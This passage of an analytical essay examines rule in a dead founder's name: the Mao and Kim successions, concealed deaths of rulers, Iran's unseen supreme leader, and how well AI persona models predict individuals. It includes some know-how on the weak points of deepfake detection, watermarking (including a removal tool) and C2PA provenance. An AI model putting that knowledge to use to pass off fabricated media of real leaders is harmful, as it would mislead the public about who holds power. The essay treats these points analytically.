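The "two whatevers", Hua's promise to uphold all of Mao's decisions and instructions, protected Hua as well as Mao's policies. The party had dismissed Deng Xiaoping in April 1976 at Mao's wish, so keeping the promise would have meant keeping Deng out. The party nevertheless restored him to his posts in July 1977. Deng was careful not to reject Mao, arguing that Mao had admitted to making mistakes and so could not have wanted people to follow his every word.

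On 11 May 1978 the newspaper *Guangming Daily* published "Practice is the Sole Criterion for Testing Truth". Hu Fuming, a philosophy teacher in Nanjing, had written the first draft, several other people had revised it, and Hu Yaobang, who ran the party's personnel department, had approved it. Its central idea came from Mao's 1937 essay *On Practice*, which argued that people must test their knowledge by applying it. Anyone who defended the "two whatevers" now had to defend Mao's decisions against his own method. Hua's side had lost the argument by the end of 1978, mainly because Deng had more support among senior officials and generals. In its 1981 resolution on party history, the Central Committee kept "Mao Zedong Thought" as a guide but separated it from Mao's own mistakes.

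### North Korea's eternal president

The North Korean arrangement lasted much longer than Hua's, probably because the man who interpreted the founder was also his son and already controlled the state. After Kim Il Sung died in July 1994, Kim Jong Il governed through what an article on E-International Relations translates as "legacy politics", or politics according to the late leader's teachings. In *Comrade Kim Il Sung Is The Eternal President Of Our Republic*, Kim Jong Il said his father had instructed him several times on how the leadership should work after his death, and that with these instructions in mind he had concluded that North Korea should have the "eternal party, state and army of Comrade Kim Il Sung". Few people, if any, could contradict his account.

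The regime observed three years of official mourning. *National Loss and the Politics of Mourning in North Korea* (Ballbach, 2020) analyses the rituals that followed the deaths of both Kims, and treats such public remembering as inherently political. In 1998 a revised constitution made Kim Il Sung the "eternal President", so that nobody else could hold the office, and divided its functions among several living officials. His son, Kim Jong Il, instead ran the party and the National Defence Commission, which oversaw the army. When Kim Jong Il died in 2011, his own son, Kim Jong Un, gave him eternal titles too, and a 2016 amendment named both dead men the country's "eternal leaders".

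The founders' teachings could support quite different policies. Daily NK's *The nuclear legacies of Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il* quotes a July 2016 statement by a government spokesman that described the denuclearisation of the Korean peninsula as the legacy of both men. In his 2018 New Year's address, Kim Jong Un announced that the country had fulfilled their wish for the strongest possible national defence. A loyal official could reconcile the two statements, because Pyongyang has usually taken denuclearisation to include the removal of American nuclear protection from the South. But the founders' wishes, as the regime reported them, would have justified either keeping nuclear weapons or negotiating them away.

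In March 2026 the regime took most of this out of the constitution. It cut every passage glorifying the two men's achievements from the preamble, according to 38 North's *Consolidating Kim’s Rule* (2026). Kim Il Sung's name appears once, down from 21 times in the 2023 version, according to the Institute for the Study of War's *North Korea’s Constitutional Amendments Cement the Regime’s Strategic Posture* (2026). Financial News' *North Korea scraps references to Kim Il Sung and Kim Jong Il* (2026) lists other deletions, including the description of Kim Il Sung as the "founder of socialist Korea" and the clause that named the document the Kim Il Sung–Kim Jong Il Constitution. The preamble does not mention an eternal president or eternal leaders in Pyongyang Examiner's 2026 translation, *Constitution of the Democratic People’s Republic of Korea (2026)*.

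The ruling party made similar cuts to its charter, according to IANS's *North Korea drops unification goal, cements Kim as sole leader* (2026). South Korea's government had released North Korea's constitution in May, and North Korea itself put the text online in November, according to Cole's *North Korea drops new constitution* (2026).

The most likely reason for the change is that the dead leaders' goals had become inconvenient. Kim Il Sung's main goal for the nation was a single Korea under a socialist government. In December 2023 Kim Jong Un declared the two Koreas separate and hostile states, and the new constitution no longer mentions reunification. The Institute for the Study of War suggests that he cut back the references to his predecessors partly to remove this contradiction and free himself from their legacies. 38 North notes that state propaganda has for years been giving more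 attention to Kim Jong Un's own achievements and less to his father's and grandfather's.

Kim Jong Un has not disowned his father and grandfather. The constitution's preamble still makes "Kimilsungism-Kimjongilism" the state's sole guiding principle, but it also commits the government to conducting all state affairs by "the ideas and intentions of the Leader", in the translation given in North Korea Leadership Watch's *DPRK Constitution 2026*. 차 and 한 (2026) point out in *북한 新헌법의 의미* ("The Meaning of North Korea's New Constitution") that this leader is now Kim Jong Un. He therefore decides what the doctrine named after his predecessors requires.

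### How soon the living departed from the founder's wishes

The arrangements usually lasted far longer than obedience to the founder. The table shows how long each arrangement stayed in place and how soon someone in power clearly went against the founder's wishes. The second column is rough because choosing the first clear departure takes some judgement.

| Founder | How long the arrangement lasted | First clear departure after the death |
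|---|---|---|
| Inca emperors | Up to about a century, until the Spanish conquest | Unknown, because only the mummies' spokesmen reported their wishes |
| Hongwu | 246 years after his death | About one year (Zhu Di's unauthorised war) |
| Eddy | 116 years so far | Almost at once (the directors filled posts without her approval) |
| Lenin | 67 years after his death | Four months (the party kept Stalin as general secretary) |
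| Mao | Just over two years after his death, for the "two whatevers" | Ten months (the party restored Deng) |
| Kim Il Sung | 28 years, for the eternal presidency | 29 years (Kim Jong Un gave up reunification) |

In four of the six cases, relatives, colleagues or appointees departed from the founder's wishes within about a year. Kim Il Sung's wishes seem to have been followed much more closely, but his son, Kim Jong Il, was the main authority on what they were. If Kim Jong Il ignored some of them in 1995, outsiders would probably not know.

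Three of the arrangements also came mainly from the heirs rather than the founder. The party built Lenin's cult against his widow's wishes, Hua's supporters wrote the "two whatevers" after Mao died, and Kim Jong Il designed the eternal presidency, whatever his father had told him. The heirs wanted the founder's authority because they lacked enough of their own. This may be why Kim Jong Un could drop so much of it after more than fourteen years in power.

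### What a system that can answer questions would change

A fixed text cannot deal with a case its writer did not foresee. Hongwu made no provision for an emperor who died without a son or a brother, and Eddy made none for the First Members' disappearance. A persona model could at least have produced an answer in both cases. Eddy's church might also have used one to obtain her "consent" to proposed amendments after 1910, though the directors or a court would still have had to decide whether the machine's consent counted as hers.

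Living interpreters have always been able to answer new questions, as the mummies' attendants did. But they have interests of their own, which listeners cannot separate from the founder's views. An AI stand-in could improve on this if rival factions could each put the same question to the same system and compare the answers. Stalin would have found it harder to define Leninism in a lecture series if Trotsky could have consulted an AI Lenin that both men accepted. Whether rivals get access depends on who controls the system, and a regime that kept Lenin's Testament from the public for three decades is unlikely to have given it to Trotsky.

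Someone would also have to decide which records to use. Mao's views when he wrote *On Practice* in 1937 might have led him to side with Deng in 1978, but in 1976 he dismissed Deng. A model built from everything Mao wrote would need some way to weigh his earlier views against his later ones, and a faction could dispute that weighting even if it could not dispute the model's answers.

Better answers from a dead founder would not help where people understand him and disobey him anyway. Lenin's advice about Stalin was specific and recent, and it addressed the question his colleagues faced. They heard it and set it aside because most of them feared Trotsky more at the time. Hongwu's list of countries not to invade was equally plain, and it was disobeyed too.

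Clear answers might even end a founder's authority sooner. Lenin's lasted 67 years partly because he could not object to anything done in his name, so each new leader could change policy and still call himself a Leninist. Kim Jong Un could run a "two hostile states" policy for more than two years before he revised the constitution to match. If an AI version of his grandfather had kept calling for reunification, Kim would have had to give way, retrain it or switch it off, and he presumably would not have given way.

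A clear public ruling can still help people who already want to resist, because each of them can see that the leader has broken the rules and knows the others see it too. Meng makes a similar case for written succession rules. An AI founder's public "no" might work the same way if enough powerful people stood to lose by ignoring it. The panacas did stand to lose, because their estates belonged to the mummies, and it took a civil war and a foreign conquest to dislodge them. Lenin's colleagues had nothing comparable at stake in May 1924, and most of those who voted to keep Stalin could expect to keep their own posts.

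## Telling whether an unseen ruler is alive when video and voice can be faked

People who quoted Lenin after his death or consulted an Inca ruler's mummy knew that the ruler was dead, but an inner circle can also keep using a ruler's authority by pretending that he is alive. Courtiers have long done this with closed carriages and forged orders. AI can now fake the ruler's face and voice on video, but it also gives everyone else a reason to doubt what they see and hear.

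### What a hidden death buys and costs

Concealing a ruler's death gives the ruling coalition time to bring a successor to the capital and secure the army's loyalty. The coalition may not need much time, since most regimes survive a ruler's death anyway.

Sultan Suleiman the Magnificent died in September 1566 while his army besieged the Hungarian fortress of Szigetvár. His grand vizier, Sokollu Mehmed Pasha, hid the death for about seven weeks and kept issuing orders in the sultan's name while a messenger fetched Selim, the only surviving son. The vizier worried about having an army far from home with no sultan to command or pay it, though nobody was disputing the succession.

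The people who hide a death can also use the time to change the succession. Qin Shi Huang, China's first emperor, died on a tour of the provinces in 210 BC. His chancellor, Li Si, and the eunuch Zhao Gao hid his death for roughly two months, until the procession reached the capital. According to the historian Sima Qian, who wrote about a century later, attendants kept bringing meals to the emperor's closed carriage, and a load of salted fish masked the smell. Li Si and Zhao Gao suppressed the emperor's letter to his eldest son, Fusu, and forged an order for Fusu to kill himself. They put a younger son on the throne, and the dynasty fell within about four years.

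The longest and most recent of these concealments followed the death of Mullah Omar, the founder of the Taliban, in April 2013. His deputy, Akhtar Mansour, ran the movement while statements appeared in Omar's name until July 2015, including a late one endorsing peace talks. Omar had avoided cameras all his life, so his followers did not expect to see him. When the Afghan government announced his death and the Taliban confirmed it, a planned round of talks fell through and some commanders refused to accept Mansour as leader. One faction broke away that November.

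Mansour's trouble shows that exposure discredits whoever benefited from the concealment. An heir posing as a deputy also cannot build his own authority. Everyone who knows the secret can leak or sell it. Suppose, for illustration, that each insider has a 1% chance of leaking in any month, independently of the others. The chance that *n* insiders keep the secret for *t* months is then 0.99 raised to the power *n* × *t*. Ten insiders would have an 82% chance of keeping it for two months, but only a 9% chance of keeping it for two years. Real insiders do better than this if they expect exposure to bring them all down. AI might reduce the number of people who have to know, since one trusted technician could replace a forger, a voice actor and a double.

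### A real video that looked fake

President Ali Bongo of Gabon had a stroke in October 2018 while visiting Saudi Arabia, and his officials were slow to admit how ill he was. For New Year 2019, the government released a short address, filmed in Morocco, in which his face was stiff and he barely moved one arm. Some opponents suggested that it was a *deepfake*, a video or recording in which AI imitates a real person. On 7 January soldiers seized the national radio station and called for an uprising, citing the address as a reason to doubt that Bongo could still do his job. Loyal forces ended the coup attempt within hours.

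Later examinations of the video found no good evidence of AI manipulation. Bongo was alive, came home and stayed in power until a later coup removed him in August 2023. His stroke probably caused the stiffness that people took for bad software. It is hard to say how much the suspicion of fakery contributed to the coup attempt. The soldiers' stated complaint was that he looked unfit, and he did look unfit in the video, so officers who believed it was real had much the same reason to act as those who thought it was fake.

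### Iran's unseen supreme leader

Iran is a longer and more recent case, though nobody has shown that its unseen ruler is dead. US and Israeli air strikes killed Ali Khamenei on 28 February 2026, and a strike also wounded his son Mojtaba. On 8 March a clerical assembly appointed Mojtaba supreme leader. Nine months later he had not appeared in public or released a new photograph, video or voice recording.

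On 5 December Iran's foreign minister, Abbas Araghchi, confirmed at the Doha Forum that he had yet to meet Khamenei, according to Israel National News' *Iran's Foreign Minister admits he has yet to meet Mojtaba Khamenei* (2026). The Russian-language site NEWSru.co.il (2026) adds that the two had not spoken by telephone. Araghchi had good reason to claim a meeting, so his admission is more believable than most official remarks about Khamenei. He said the lack of a meeting did not matter, because the leader was in "full control" and could communicate with officials by other means.

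Other officials claim to have met him. President Masoud Pezeshkian said in August that the two had talked for seven hours, and in late October the judiciary announced that its chief, Gholamhossein Mohseni Ejei, had seen him. The judiciary gave no date or place and released no pictures. Officials explain the secrecy by saying that Khamenei is recovering from his wounds and that the United States or Israel might kill him if they found him. The danger is real, given how his father died, but it would also make a convenient excuse.

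Iran's enemies disagree with Tehran about who is in charge, but they mostly agree that Khamenei is alive. The CIA's director, John Ratcliffe, said on 5 December that the Revolutionary Guards, Iran's most powerful military force, were "calling the shots" and could remove Khamenei. Rudaw's *CIA chief says IRGC calls the shots in Iran* (2026) points out that the constitution gives the Guards no such authority. Stephen N R's Gulf News article, *‘They are calling the shots’*, notes that Ratcliffe did not disclose the intelligence behind his view, and warns against treating Khamenei's absence as proof that he has lost power. President Trump said in August that Khamenei was "very seriously wounded" but probably not dead. Israeli officials also say that he survived with severe wounds, according to Perry's *Conversion therapy, fertility treatment in London and disputed succession* (2026). Both governments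 would gain from telling Iranians that they had no leader, so the fact that neither has done so is some evidence that he is alive.

He is therefore probably alive, but how much he decides is far less clear. In *Is Iran's new supreme leader taking up the reins of power?*, a June report for the news agency AFP, Williams (2026) quoted one scholar who thought he was probably overseeing the general direction of policy, and another who thought power lay with an "informal committee" of Guards commanders and senior politicians. Araghchi said in July that a six-member committee had led the nuclear talks, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran FM reveals security committee led nuclear talks*.

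#### Messages, pictures and an old clip

All of Khamenei's messages have been in writing. About a dozen had appeared by early June, read aloud by television presenters or clerics. His office released some in handwriting attributed to him. In July the Saudi broadcaster Al Hadath quoted an unnamed Israeli defence source as saying that Ahmad Vahidi and senior officers of the Guards were drafting the statements, and that Khamenei had left Iran. Nobody has confirmed either claim, and the source came from a country at war with Iran. Most leaders have staff who write for them, so it matters more whether Khamenei reads and approves the words, which the text alone cannot show.

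Some of his online profile pictures were altered with AI. An office might do this only to improve a poor photograph of a man who had always avoided publicity, but the alteration makes any later picture easier to doubt.

On 9 August the Iranian news agency Mehr published a video of Mojtaba Khamenei talking with a group of men. It lasted less than 15 seconds and came with no date or place, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Iran releases undated video of Supreme Leader Mojtaba Khamenei*. An Iranian source soon told the Russian agency TASS that the video was recorded before his appointment and that he was in good health, the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva reported. On 24 August Iranian media released more undated archive footage. A still from it appears in the Reuters report *Iran's disfigured supreme leader remains invisible six months into an existential war* (Hafezi and McDowall, 2026).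 The footage may well be genuine, but without a date it provides no evidence that he was alive in August.

The Tehran newspaper *Hamshahri* argues that there is no audio because a recording could reveal his location through room echo, power-grid hum, background noise or microphone characteristics, and his health through his breathing. The opposition broadcaster Iran International, in a piece reposted by Gooya News, objected that *Hamshahri* had not explained why technicians could not clean the recording first. The newspaper's argument also would not rule out using a synthetic voice, since a computer-generated recording would contain no sound from the room he is in.

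Iran could have made a convincing video of a healthy leader and has had an obvious reason to, but its media have released old footage and written text instead. Khamenei may be well enough to object to a fake, or his officials may think that an exposed fake would do more damage than silence. American and Israeli intelligence agencies would examine any new recording closely and would readily announce it if they found it was fake.

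#### What his absence has cost

By July his absence was already causing the regime trouble. More than 20 of the Iranians Reuters contacted over several weeks raised it as a concern, according to *How the absence of Iran's new supreme leader is becoming a liability* (2026), the agency's report in The Straits Times. He had missed the main ceremonies of his father's funeral that week and did not send even a written message. His three brothers prayed over the coffin, and a grandson of Ayatollah Khomeini was due to speak for him at a mourning ceremony the next day.

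Some loyalists were uneasy too. A member of the Basij, a pro-government militia, told Hafezi and McDowall in August that he believed Khamenei was making the key decisions but that the lack of even a photograph was hurting morale. Alex Vatanka of the Middle East Institute in Washington described a more practical problem to them. Either a deal with the United States or a decision to keep fighting would need the leader's unmistakable approval, but in his absence "rival factions can all claim to know what the leader really wants". Stalin and Trotsky made similar claims about Lenin's wishes.

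Despite these problems, the political system was still working after nine months of war, blockade and economic crisis. In early December a leading association of Qom's seminary teachers recognised Khamenei as a *marja*, one of the highest authorities in Shia Islam, although he had not appeared. War may make his absence easier to excuse, and institutions such as the Guards and the national security council can run much of the state without him. A personalist regime with weaker institutions would probably find it much harder to survive nine months of silence from its ruler.

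### How outsiders can check

Checking a doubtful recording means finding out both whether AI made it and whether the ruler was alive and competent on the day it was released. Most technical tools address only the first question. Iran's August clip could pass every test for AI, and the ruler's condition that month would still be unknown.

**Live two-way contact** is the most useful check short of meeting in person. The caller asks something unexpected, preferably about a private matter that never appeared in writing, and watches for delay or evasion. Live calls used to be strong evidence, but criminals have learned to fake them. In early 2024 an employee of the engineering firm Arup in Hong Kong paid out about 25 million US dollars after a video conference in which the other participants were deepfakes of colleagues. That September someone posing as Ukraine's former foreign minister, Dmytro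 Kuleba, spoke live with the US senator Ben Cardin. The face and voice were convincing, but Cardin became suspicious because the questions were out of character. A caller who knew the ruler well would be a better judge than one who knew him only from television. A regime can refuse the call, and a ruler in hiding has a plausible reason to do so.

**Dated references**, like the newspaper in a hostage photograph, show that a message is recent. If a ruler comments on last night's football result, he cannot have recorded the comment last week. When voices were hard to fake, this was good evidence that he was alive, but a voice model can now produce that comment as easily as any other. In a written message, the reference proves only that whoever wrote it was alive. Dated references are now useful mainly when they are missing, because a regime that could easily include one and repeatedly does not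 may have nothing recent to show.

Witnesses who are independent of the regime are harder to fake than video or voice. A president who owes his position to the system would probably report a meeting with the ruler whether or not it took place. A foreign envoy, or a doctor chosen by a rival faction, would have less reason to lie, especially if he had known the ruler before and could talk to him alone for an hour. A glimpse from across a square is weaker evidence, because it could be a double. Even a good witness can report only on the ruler's condition that day, and a sick ruler can seem better than he is for an hour.

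**Watermarks** are hidden signals that some companies' AI tools put into everything they generate. Google's SynthID is the best known. Finding a watermark is good evidence that AI produced or edited the file, but its absence shows very little, because a government can use a model that doesn't add one or try to remove it afterward. In 2025, researchers at the University of Waterloo published UnMarker, a tool that could remove watermarks from AI images even if its user didn't know how they worked.

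**Provenance records** document where a file came from. Under the C2PA standard, which camera makers, software companies and news organisations support, a device or program attaches a signed record of how it made or edited the file. Anyone can check that the signature is valid and that nobody has altered the file since. But the signature shows who signed the file, not whether its content is true, and a state broadcaster can sign whatever it likes. A certified camera can also film a fake playing on a screen. Nikon revoked its certificates in September 2025 after a photographer got one of its cameras to sign an image that came from elsewhere. Viewers often don't see these records. When *The Washington Post* uploaded an AI video with such a record to eight platforms in October 2025, only YouTube told users that it was not real, and it put the notice in the video's description.

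**Detection tools** look for traces that AI leaves in a picture or voice. They do well on the collections of fakes used to train them, but much worse on new ones. *Deepfake-Eval-2024* (Chandra, Murtfeldt and colleagues, 2025) tested them on material that circulated online in 2024. The leading open-source detectors scored 50% lower on video and 48% lower on audio than in older tests, on a standard measure of how well they separate fakes from real files. Commercial tools did better, but not as well as human forensic analysts. A 2025 review of 16 detectors by Australia's national science agency and a South Korean university found that none could reliably spot real-world deepfakes.

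One type of deepfake detector looks for the tiny changes in skin colour that come with each heartbeat, which early deepfakes lacked. *High-quality deepfakes have a heart!* (Seibold, Wisotzky and colleagues, 2025) found a realistic pulse in recent face-swapped videos, carried over from the person whose movements had driven the fake. A dead ruler's face could therefore show a living actor's heartbeat. Generators have also improved since 2025, so a detector's score from that year is a poor guide to how it would perform on a fake made by a government at the end of 2026.

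Ordinary people are little better than chance at recognising deepfakes. Diel and colleagues (2024) combined 56 studies and found an average accuracy of about 56%, where guessing would give 50%.

### Why people disbelieve real footage

Once people know that anyone can fake a video, they can dismiss a real one. A politician caught on film, for example, can say that the film is fake. The law professors Bobby Chesney and Danielle Citron call this benefit to dishonest people the *liar's dividend*. An unseen ruler who wants people to believe a real recording has the opposite problem, because his opponents can say that AI made it.

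People are especially likely to doubt recordings from an institution that has been caught altering something. In March 2024 news agencies withdrew a family photograph of Catherine, Princess of Wales, who had not made an official public appearance since Christmas, because it had been edited. Twelve days later she announced in a video that she had cancer, and some people online insisted that the genuine video was AI-generated. Most autocrats have a far less trusting audience than she had.

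There is some evidence that people still trust video more than text. In experiments with more than 15,000 American adults, Schiff, Schiff and Bueno found in *The Liar's Dividend* (2024) that politicians could win back support by calling a true scandal fake when people had read about it, but generally not when they had watched it. Those participants were judging gaffes and scandals, though, not a leader who had been missing for months, and they took part before AI video became as good and as common as it is now.

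If Mojtaba Khamenei released a new recording tomorrow, it would probably reassure the Basij member but leave many of the regime's opponents unconvinced. To convince them, he would have to appear in front of people they trust, and the danger of assassination discourages that. Synthetic media therefore makes it slightly easier to hide a ruler's death, but also harder to prove that a ruler is alive. The second effect may matter more to regimes, since at any time rulers who are alive but rumoured to be dead far outnumber those who are dead but officially alive.

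### How far an undated clip should change an estimate

Analysts can use Bayes' rule to update their estimate when ambiguous evidence arrives. They start with the probability, before seeing the evidence, that the ruler is dead or incapacitated. They then compare how likely the evidence would be in that case with how likely it would be if he were healthy.

Suppose there is a 20% chance that an unseen ruler is dead or incapacitated. A regime in that position would have a 60% chance of releasing an undated clip, because it has nothing newer, while a regime with a healthy ruler would have a 15% chance. Out of 100 such situations, 20 involve a dead or incapacitated ruler, and 12 of those produce a clip. The other 80 involve a healthy ruler, and 12 of those also produce a clip. Half of the clips therefore come from regimes whose ruler is dead or incapacitated, so a clip released to reassure people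 should raise the estimate from 20% to 50%.

The table applies the same method to other evidence, starting from 20% each time.

| Evidence | Likelihood if dead or incapacitated | Likelihood if healthy | New estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Undated clip | 60% | 15% | 50% |
| Absence from his father's funeral | 95% | 50% | 32% |
| A loyal minister reports a meeting | 60% | 80% | 16% |
| An independent envoy reports an hour's private talk | 1% | 30% | 1% |

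The envoy's report is nearly conclusive evidence of whether the ruler is alive, but a loyal minister's word is very weak evidence because he would probably say the same thing either way.

Analysts cannot treat these results as independent. Counting a second undated clip as separate evidence would raise the estimated probability that the ruler is alive from 50% to 80%, but a regime that has decided to use old footage will probably use it more than once, so the second clip adds little.

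The answer also depends on which possibilities the calculation includes. Iranian officials describe Khamenei as disfigured but able to work. The government of such a ruler might be as likely to rely on old footage as it would be if he were dead. Suppose that half of the 80 rulers who can still govern are in that condition, with the same 60% chance that a clip is released. They would account for 24 clips, the healthy rulers for 6, and the dead or incapacitated for 12, so the estimate would rise only to 29%. This version of the calculation fits Iran better, and the hostile governments' belief that Khamenei survived should lower the figure further.

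## Testing whether an AI can decide as a dead ruler would have

A synthetic video can show a dead ruler giving an order, but someone has to choose the order. While the deaths of Suleiman and Mullah Omar were kept secret, a vizier and a deputy made the decisions. An AI stand-in would have to make them itself, and they would have to be close to the ruler's own if he wanted his programme to outlast him. Current models are fairly good at predicting how ordinary people answer surveys, but poor at predicting what people do when money is at stake. There seems to be no published test of whether a model can predict a head of state's decisions.

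### Three designs

In the simplest design, the ruler leaves written directives that set out his goals, his priorities and the things he would never accept. After his death, officials describe a situation to a language model, which applies the relevant passages and produces an order with reasons. Officials can check those reasons against the text, whereas nobody could check the answers attributed to an Inca ruler's mummy. The ruler has to be candid and far-sighted, because he must write down what he really wants and which aim should give way when two conflict. In situations he did not foresee, the model can reason from the purpose of his rules, but the order is then partly the model's own work.

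An AI deciding in a dead ruler's place might follow his written rules more strictly than he would have. In *Judge AI* (2026), researchers gave a language model the same cases that human judges had decided in an earlier experiment. The model applied precedent more accurately than the judges did, and its formalism closely matched that of a group of students. Rulers often make exceptions to their own rules, and a system that applied those rules literally would decide differently in those cases, though its strictness may appeal to a ruler who distrusts his heirs.

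A persona model works from the ruler's records rather than his instructions. Its builders collect speeches, letters, minutes and interviews, and either train an existing language model further on them or supply them with each question. The model uses its general knowledge to fill gaps in the records. CBS News' *AI companies are creating "generative ghosts" of deceased loved ones* describes startups that already do this for bereaved families with emails, photos and voice recordings. A ruler would need to leave private records of his decisions, including what he knew at the time and the reasons he kept from the public. His speeches alone would mostly teach the model what he wanted an audience to believe. Many autocrats would hesitate to keep such records because they would be very useful to a rival.

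A whole-brain emulation would copy the ruler's brain instead of predicting his decisions from his words. According to the summary in *The State of Brain Emulation Report 2025 launched*, its builders would have to record the brain's activity, reconstruct its wiring and model both on a computer. The ruler would have to sit for the recordings while alive. He would also have to arrange for doctors to preserve his brain when he died, because mapping the wiring usually involves cutting the brain into very thin slices.

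### What parties have built for dead politicians

The best-known model of a dead politician imitates Vladimir Zhirinovsky, who led the far-right Liberal Democratic Party of Russia (LDPR) until he died in April 2022. In June 2023 the party presented a chatbot with his voice and manner at an economic forum in St Petersburg. The party said the training material included more than 18,000 hours of his speeches and interviews, according to The Moscow Times' *Russian Far-Right Party Unveils AI Chatbot of Deceased Leader* (2023). It had earlier described the project's purpose as exclusively educational, according to Ukrainska Pravda's *Russians plan to create neural network based on dead right-wing politician* (2023).

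At its launch, the Zhirinovsky chatbot told the audience that Russia's victory in Ukraine was inevitable, which matched the government's line. Zhirinovsky had predicted the invasion to within two days, but before it began he was in hospital with COVID-19 and in an induced coma. He may never have given a considered opinion on how the war was going, so nobody can check the chatbot's answer against his.

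Meduza's *A Russian Nostradamus to rival The Simpsons* (2025) calls the Zhirinovsky chatbot's model "primitive" and attributes the idea to a political consultant. The chatbot makes no decisions. Leonid Slutsky, the chairman whom Kremlin officials picked, runs the party with the Kremlin's domestic policy team. Zhirinovsky's image is still useful to them. One official whose job was to lift the party into second place in a region did so partly by flooding social media with clips of Zhirinovsky's "prophecies".

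The LDPR may no longer be able to use Neuro-Zhirinovsky in campaigns. Business Magazine's *Russian Parliament Restricts Use of AI Avatars in Election Campaigns* (2026) reports that the State Duma passed a law in April 2026 allowing AI likenesses only of adult citizens who have agreed in writing. Zhirinovsky is dead and cannot give that consent. www1.ru's *Neuro-Zhirinovsky will not be allowed to campaign in elections* (2026) had reported that the bill would ban the use of dead people's voices and images outright.

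Politicians in Indonesia and India have used AI videos of dead leaders to deliver their own messages. Before Indonesia's February 2024 election, a deputy chairman of Golkar, the party through which the dictator Suharto had ruled, posted a video in which Suharto, who died in 2008, asked people to vote for the party's candidates. In the Indian state of Tamil Nadu, the governing DMK party showed AI videos of its former leader M. Karunanidhi, who died in 2018. In one from January 2024, he praised the leadership of his son M. K. Stalin, the state's chief minister. These videos are more like the forged letter from China's first emperor than an AI stand-in, because living people chose the message.

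The CIA may have the nearest thing to a working model of a ruler's judgement. It has spent about two years developing a tool that lets its analysts question virtual versions of foreign presidents and prime ministers to help predict what those leaders will do, according to The Star's *CIA’s chatbot stands in for world leaders* (2025). The agency can check these predictions against what the real leader later does, but a dead ruler's officials could not.

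### How well models predict individuals

The usual starting point is *AI Simulations Grounded in Rich Self-Reports Increase Accuracy and Reduce Distortion* (Park, Zou and colleagues, 2024). The study first appeared in 2024 as *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People*, and the researchers revised it in November 2026 using a newer model, Claude Opus 5.5. An AI interviewer talked to 1,052 American adults for about two hours each. The participants also completed surveys and experiments, and repeated them two weeks later. The researchers then gave the model different amounts of information about each person and asked it to predict that person's answers, which it had not seen, to questions from a long-running survey of American attitudes.

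| Information about the person | Survey answers predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Demographic facts only | 60.4% |
| Other survey answers | 69.3% |
| Interview | 69.4% |
| Interview and other survey answers | 72.8% |
| The same, with a model also trained on other participants | 75.2% |
| The participant's own answers two weeks later | 79.5% |

People often misread the 85% figure that made the 2024 version famous. *Identity from the Outside* (2026) explains that the imitations were 85% as accurate as the participants were at reproducing their own answers. By a similar calculation, the 72.8% in the table is about 92% of the participants' own accuracy. The paper also notes that the study did not test whether an imitation would convince people who knew the person well, or whether it would hold up over time.

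The results were much worse for five economic games in which participants' choices affected how much money they received. On a scale from 0 to 1, the model's average error was 0.29 when it had both the interview and the survey answers. Predicting the average choice for every player would have given an error of 0.28. When participants played again two weeks later, their choices differed from their first ones by 0.21. Giving the model more information about a person did not help. Its choices stayed too close to those that would earn the most money, a distortion that Park and colleagues call *hyper-rationality*. Models with extra training had an error of 0.24, but they achieved this by giving nearly everyone the same answer.

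Another group of studies uses the public dataset Twin-2K-500, which contains the answers of 2,058 Americans to more than 500 questions. Early tests of *digital twins*, persona models of these people, were encouraging. *Synthetic Personalities* (2026) gives their accuracy as about 72%, or 88% of the participants' own consistency. Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, then invited the same people back for 19 new studies and compared their answers with their twins' on 164 outcomes. The twins scored 74.8% on a measure of how close their answers were to the participants'. Models given only a person's demographic facts scored 74.6%, models given no information about the person 73.4%, and random answers 62.9%.

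Accuracy can look good because most people give similar answers. Correlation is a better measure of whether a twin captures how one person differs from another, where 1 means a perfect match in ranking and 0 means none. Peng and colleagues found an average correlation of 0.20, about the same as between height and intelligence. Other models, including GPT-5 and Gemini 3 Pro, did little better, and the best version reached 0.23. *Large Language Models as Digital Twins* (2026) reports a similar problem with personality questionnaires, where low average error often meant only that the model had stayed close to the population average.

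Park and colleagues' revised study answers part of this criticism. With only demographic facts, their model also behaved like a generic American. Its answers matched those of a model given no information about the person 75% of the time, and the actual person's answers only 61% of the time. With the interview and surveys, its answers matched the person's 73% of the time and the generic model's 64% of the time. Better models and fuller records seem to produce a more individual likeness, at least for attitudes. Peng and colleagues' studies included many new and unusual tasks, which may be why their results were weaker.

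A ruler differs from these participants in ways that mostly make him harder to copy. Peng and colleagues' twins were less accurate for people with strong political views than for moderates, and less accurate on political questions than on many others. They were also more likely than their human counterparts to answer that people are fair and can be trusted, which would be a serious flaw in a copy of a ruler as suspicious as Stalin.

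A ruler leaves far more material than a two-hour interview, but it is unclear how much this would help. When Park and colleagues deleted 80% of each interview, accuracy fell only from 69.4% to 67.1%. More of the same kind of material may add little, though secret minutes might contain information that no interview would.

### Predicting people who hold power

Some researchers have tried to predict officials' decisions, which is closer to deciding as a dead ruler would have. *Persona-driven Simulation of Voting Behavior in the European Parliament* (2025) used persona models to predict how individual members voted. The models leaned towards the centre-left. National party was the main influence on members, but party membership would not help predict an autocrat's decisions, because he tells his party how to vote.

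*DRAssist* (2025) describes an older method that correctly predicted 83% of individual votes on the US Supreme Court. The method ignored the content of the case and used past voting patterns and the other eight judges' votes in the same case. A dead ruler has no colleagues whose votes on the same question could be used to predict his. *Toward a digital twin of U.S. Congress* (2025) built models of members from their official tweets and argues that they qualify as digital twins. But tweets mainly record how politicians present themselves, and a model could imitate a member's tweets well and still vote quite differently from the member.

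### Why a crisis is harder than a questionnaire

A survey lists the possible answers, whereas a ruler in a crisis may have to think of one that nobody has offered him. He also chooses which reports to believe, whom to consult and whether to decide that day. None of the survey studies tests these choices.

Survey questions also tend to be about opinions that people have held for years and may mention in passing. Park and colleagues estimate that their interviews directly contained the answer to about one survey question in ten, and some basis for inferring the answer to about four in ten. A ruler's archive may contain no such evidence of what he would have done about a coup in a neighbouring country or a weapon invented after his death.

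The poor results on the economic games are a bad sign, because those games come closest to a decision with consequences. Park and colleagues suggest that interviews may reveal the values people express without showing how they act under different incentives. This gap between values and actions could easily be wider for a ruler, who has good reasons to hide the point at which he would back down, even from his own generals. His records may therefore consistently make him look tougher than he was.

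Sometimes a ruler does not know what he will do. On 30 October 1956 Khrushchev and the other Soviet leaders agreed to pull their troops out of Hungary, where an uprising had begun a week earlier. The next day they changed their minds, and on 4 November the Soviet army attacked Budapest. A perfect copy of Khrushchev could have given either answer, depending on the day and the reports it received.

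### Twenty decisions in a row

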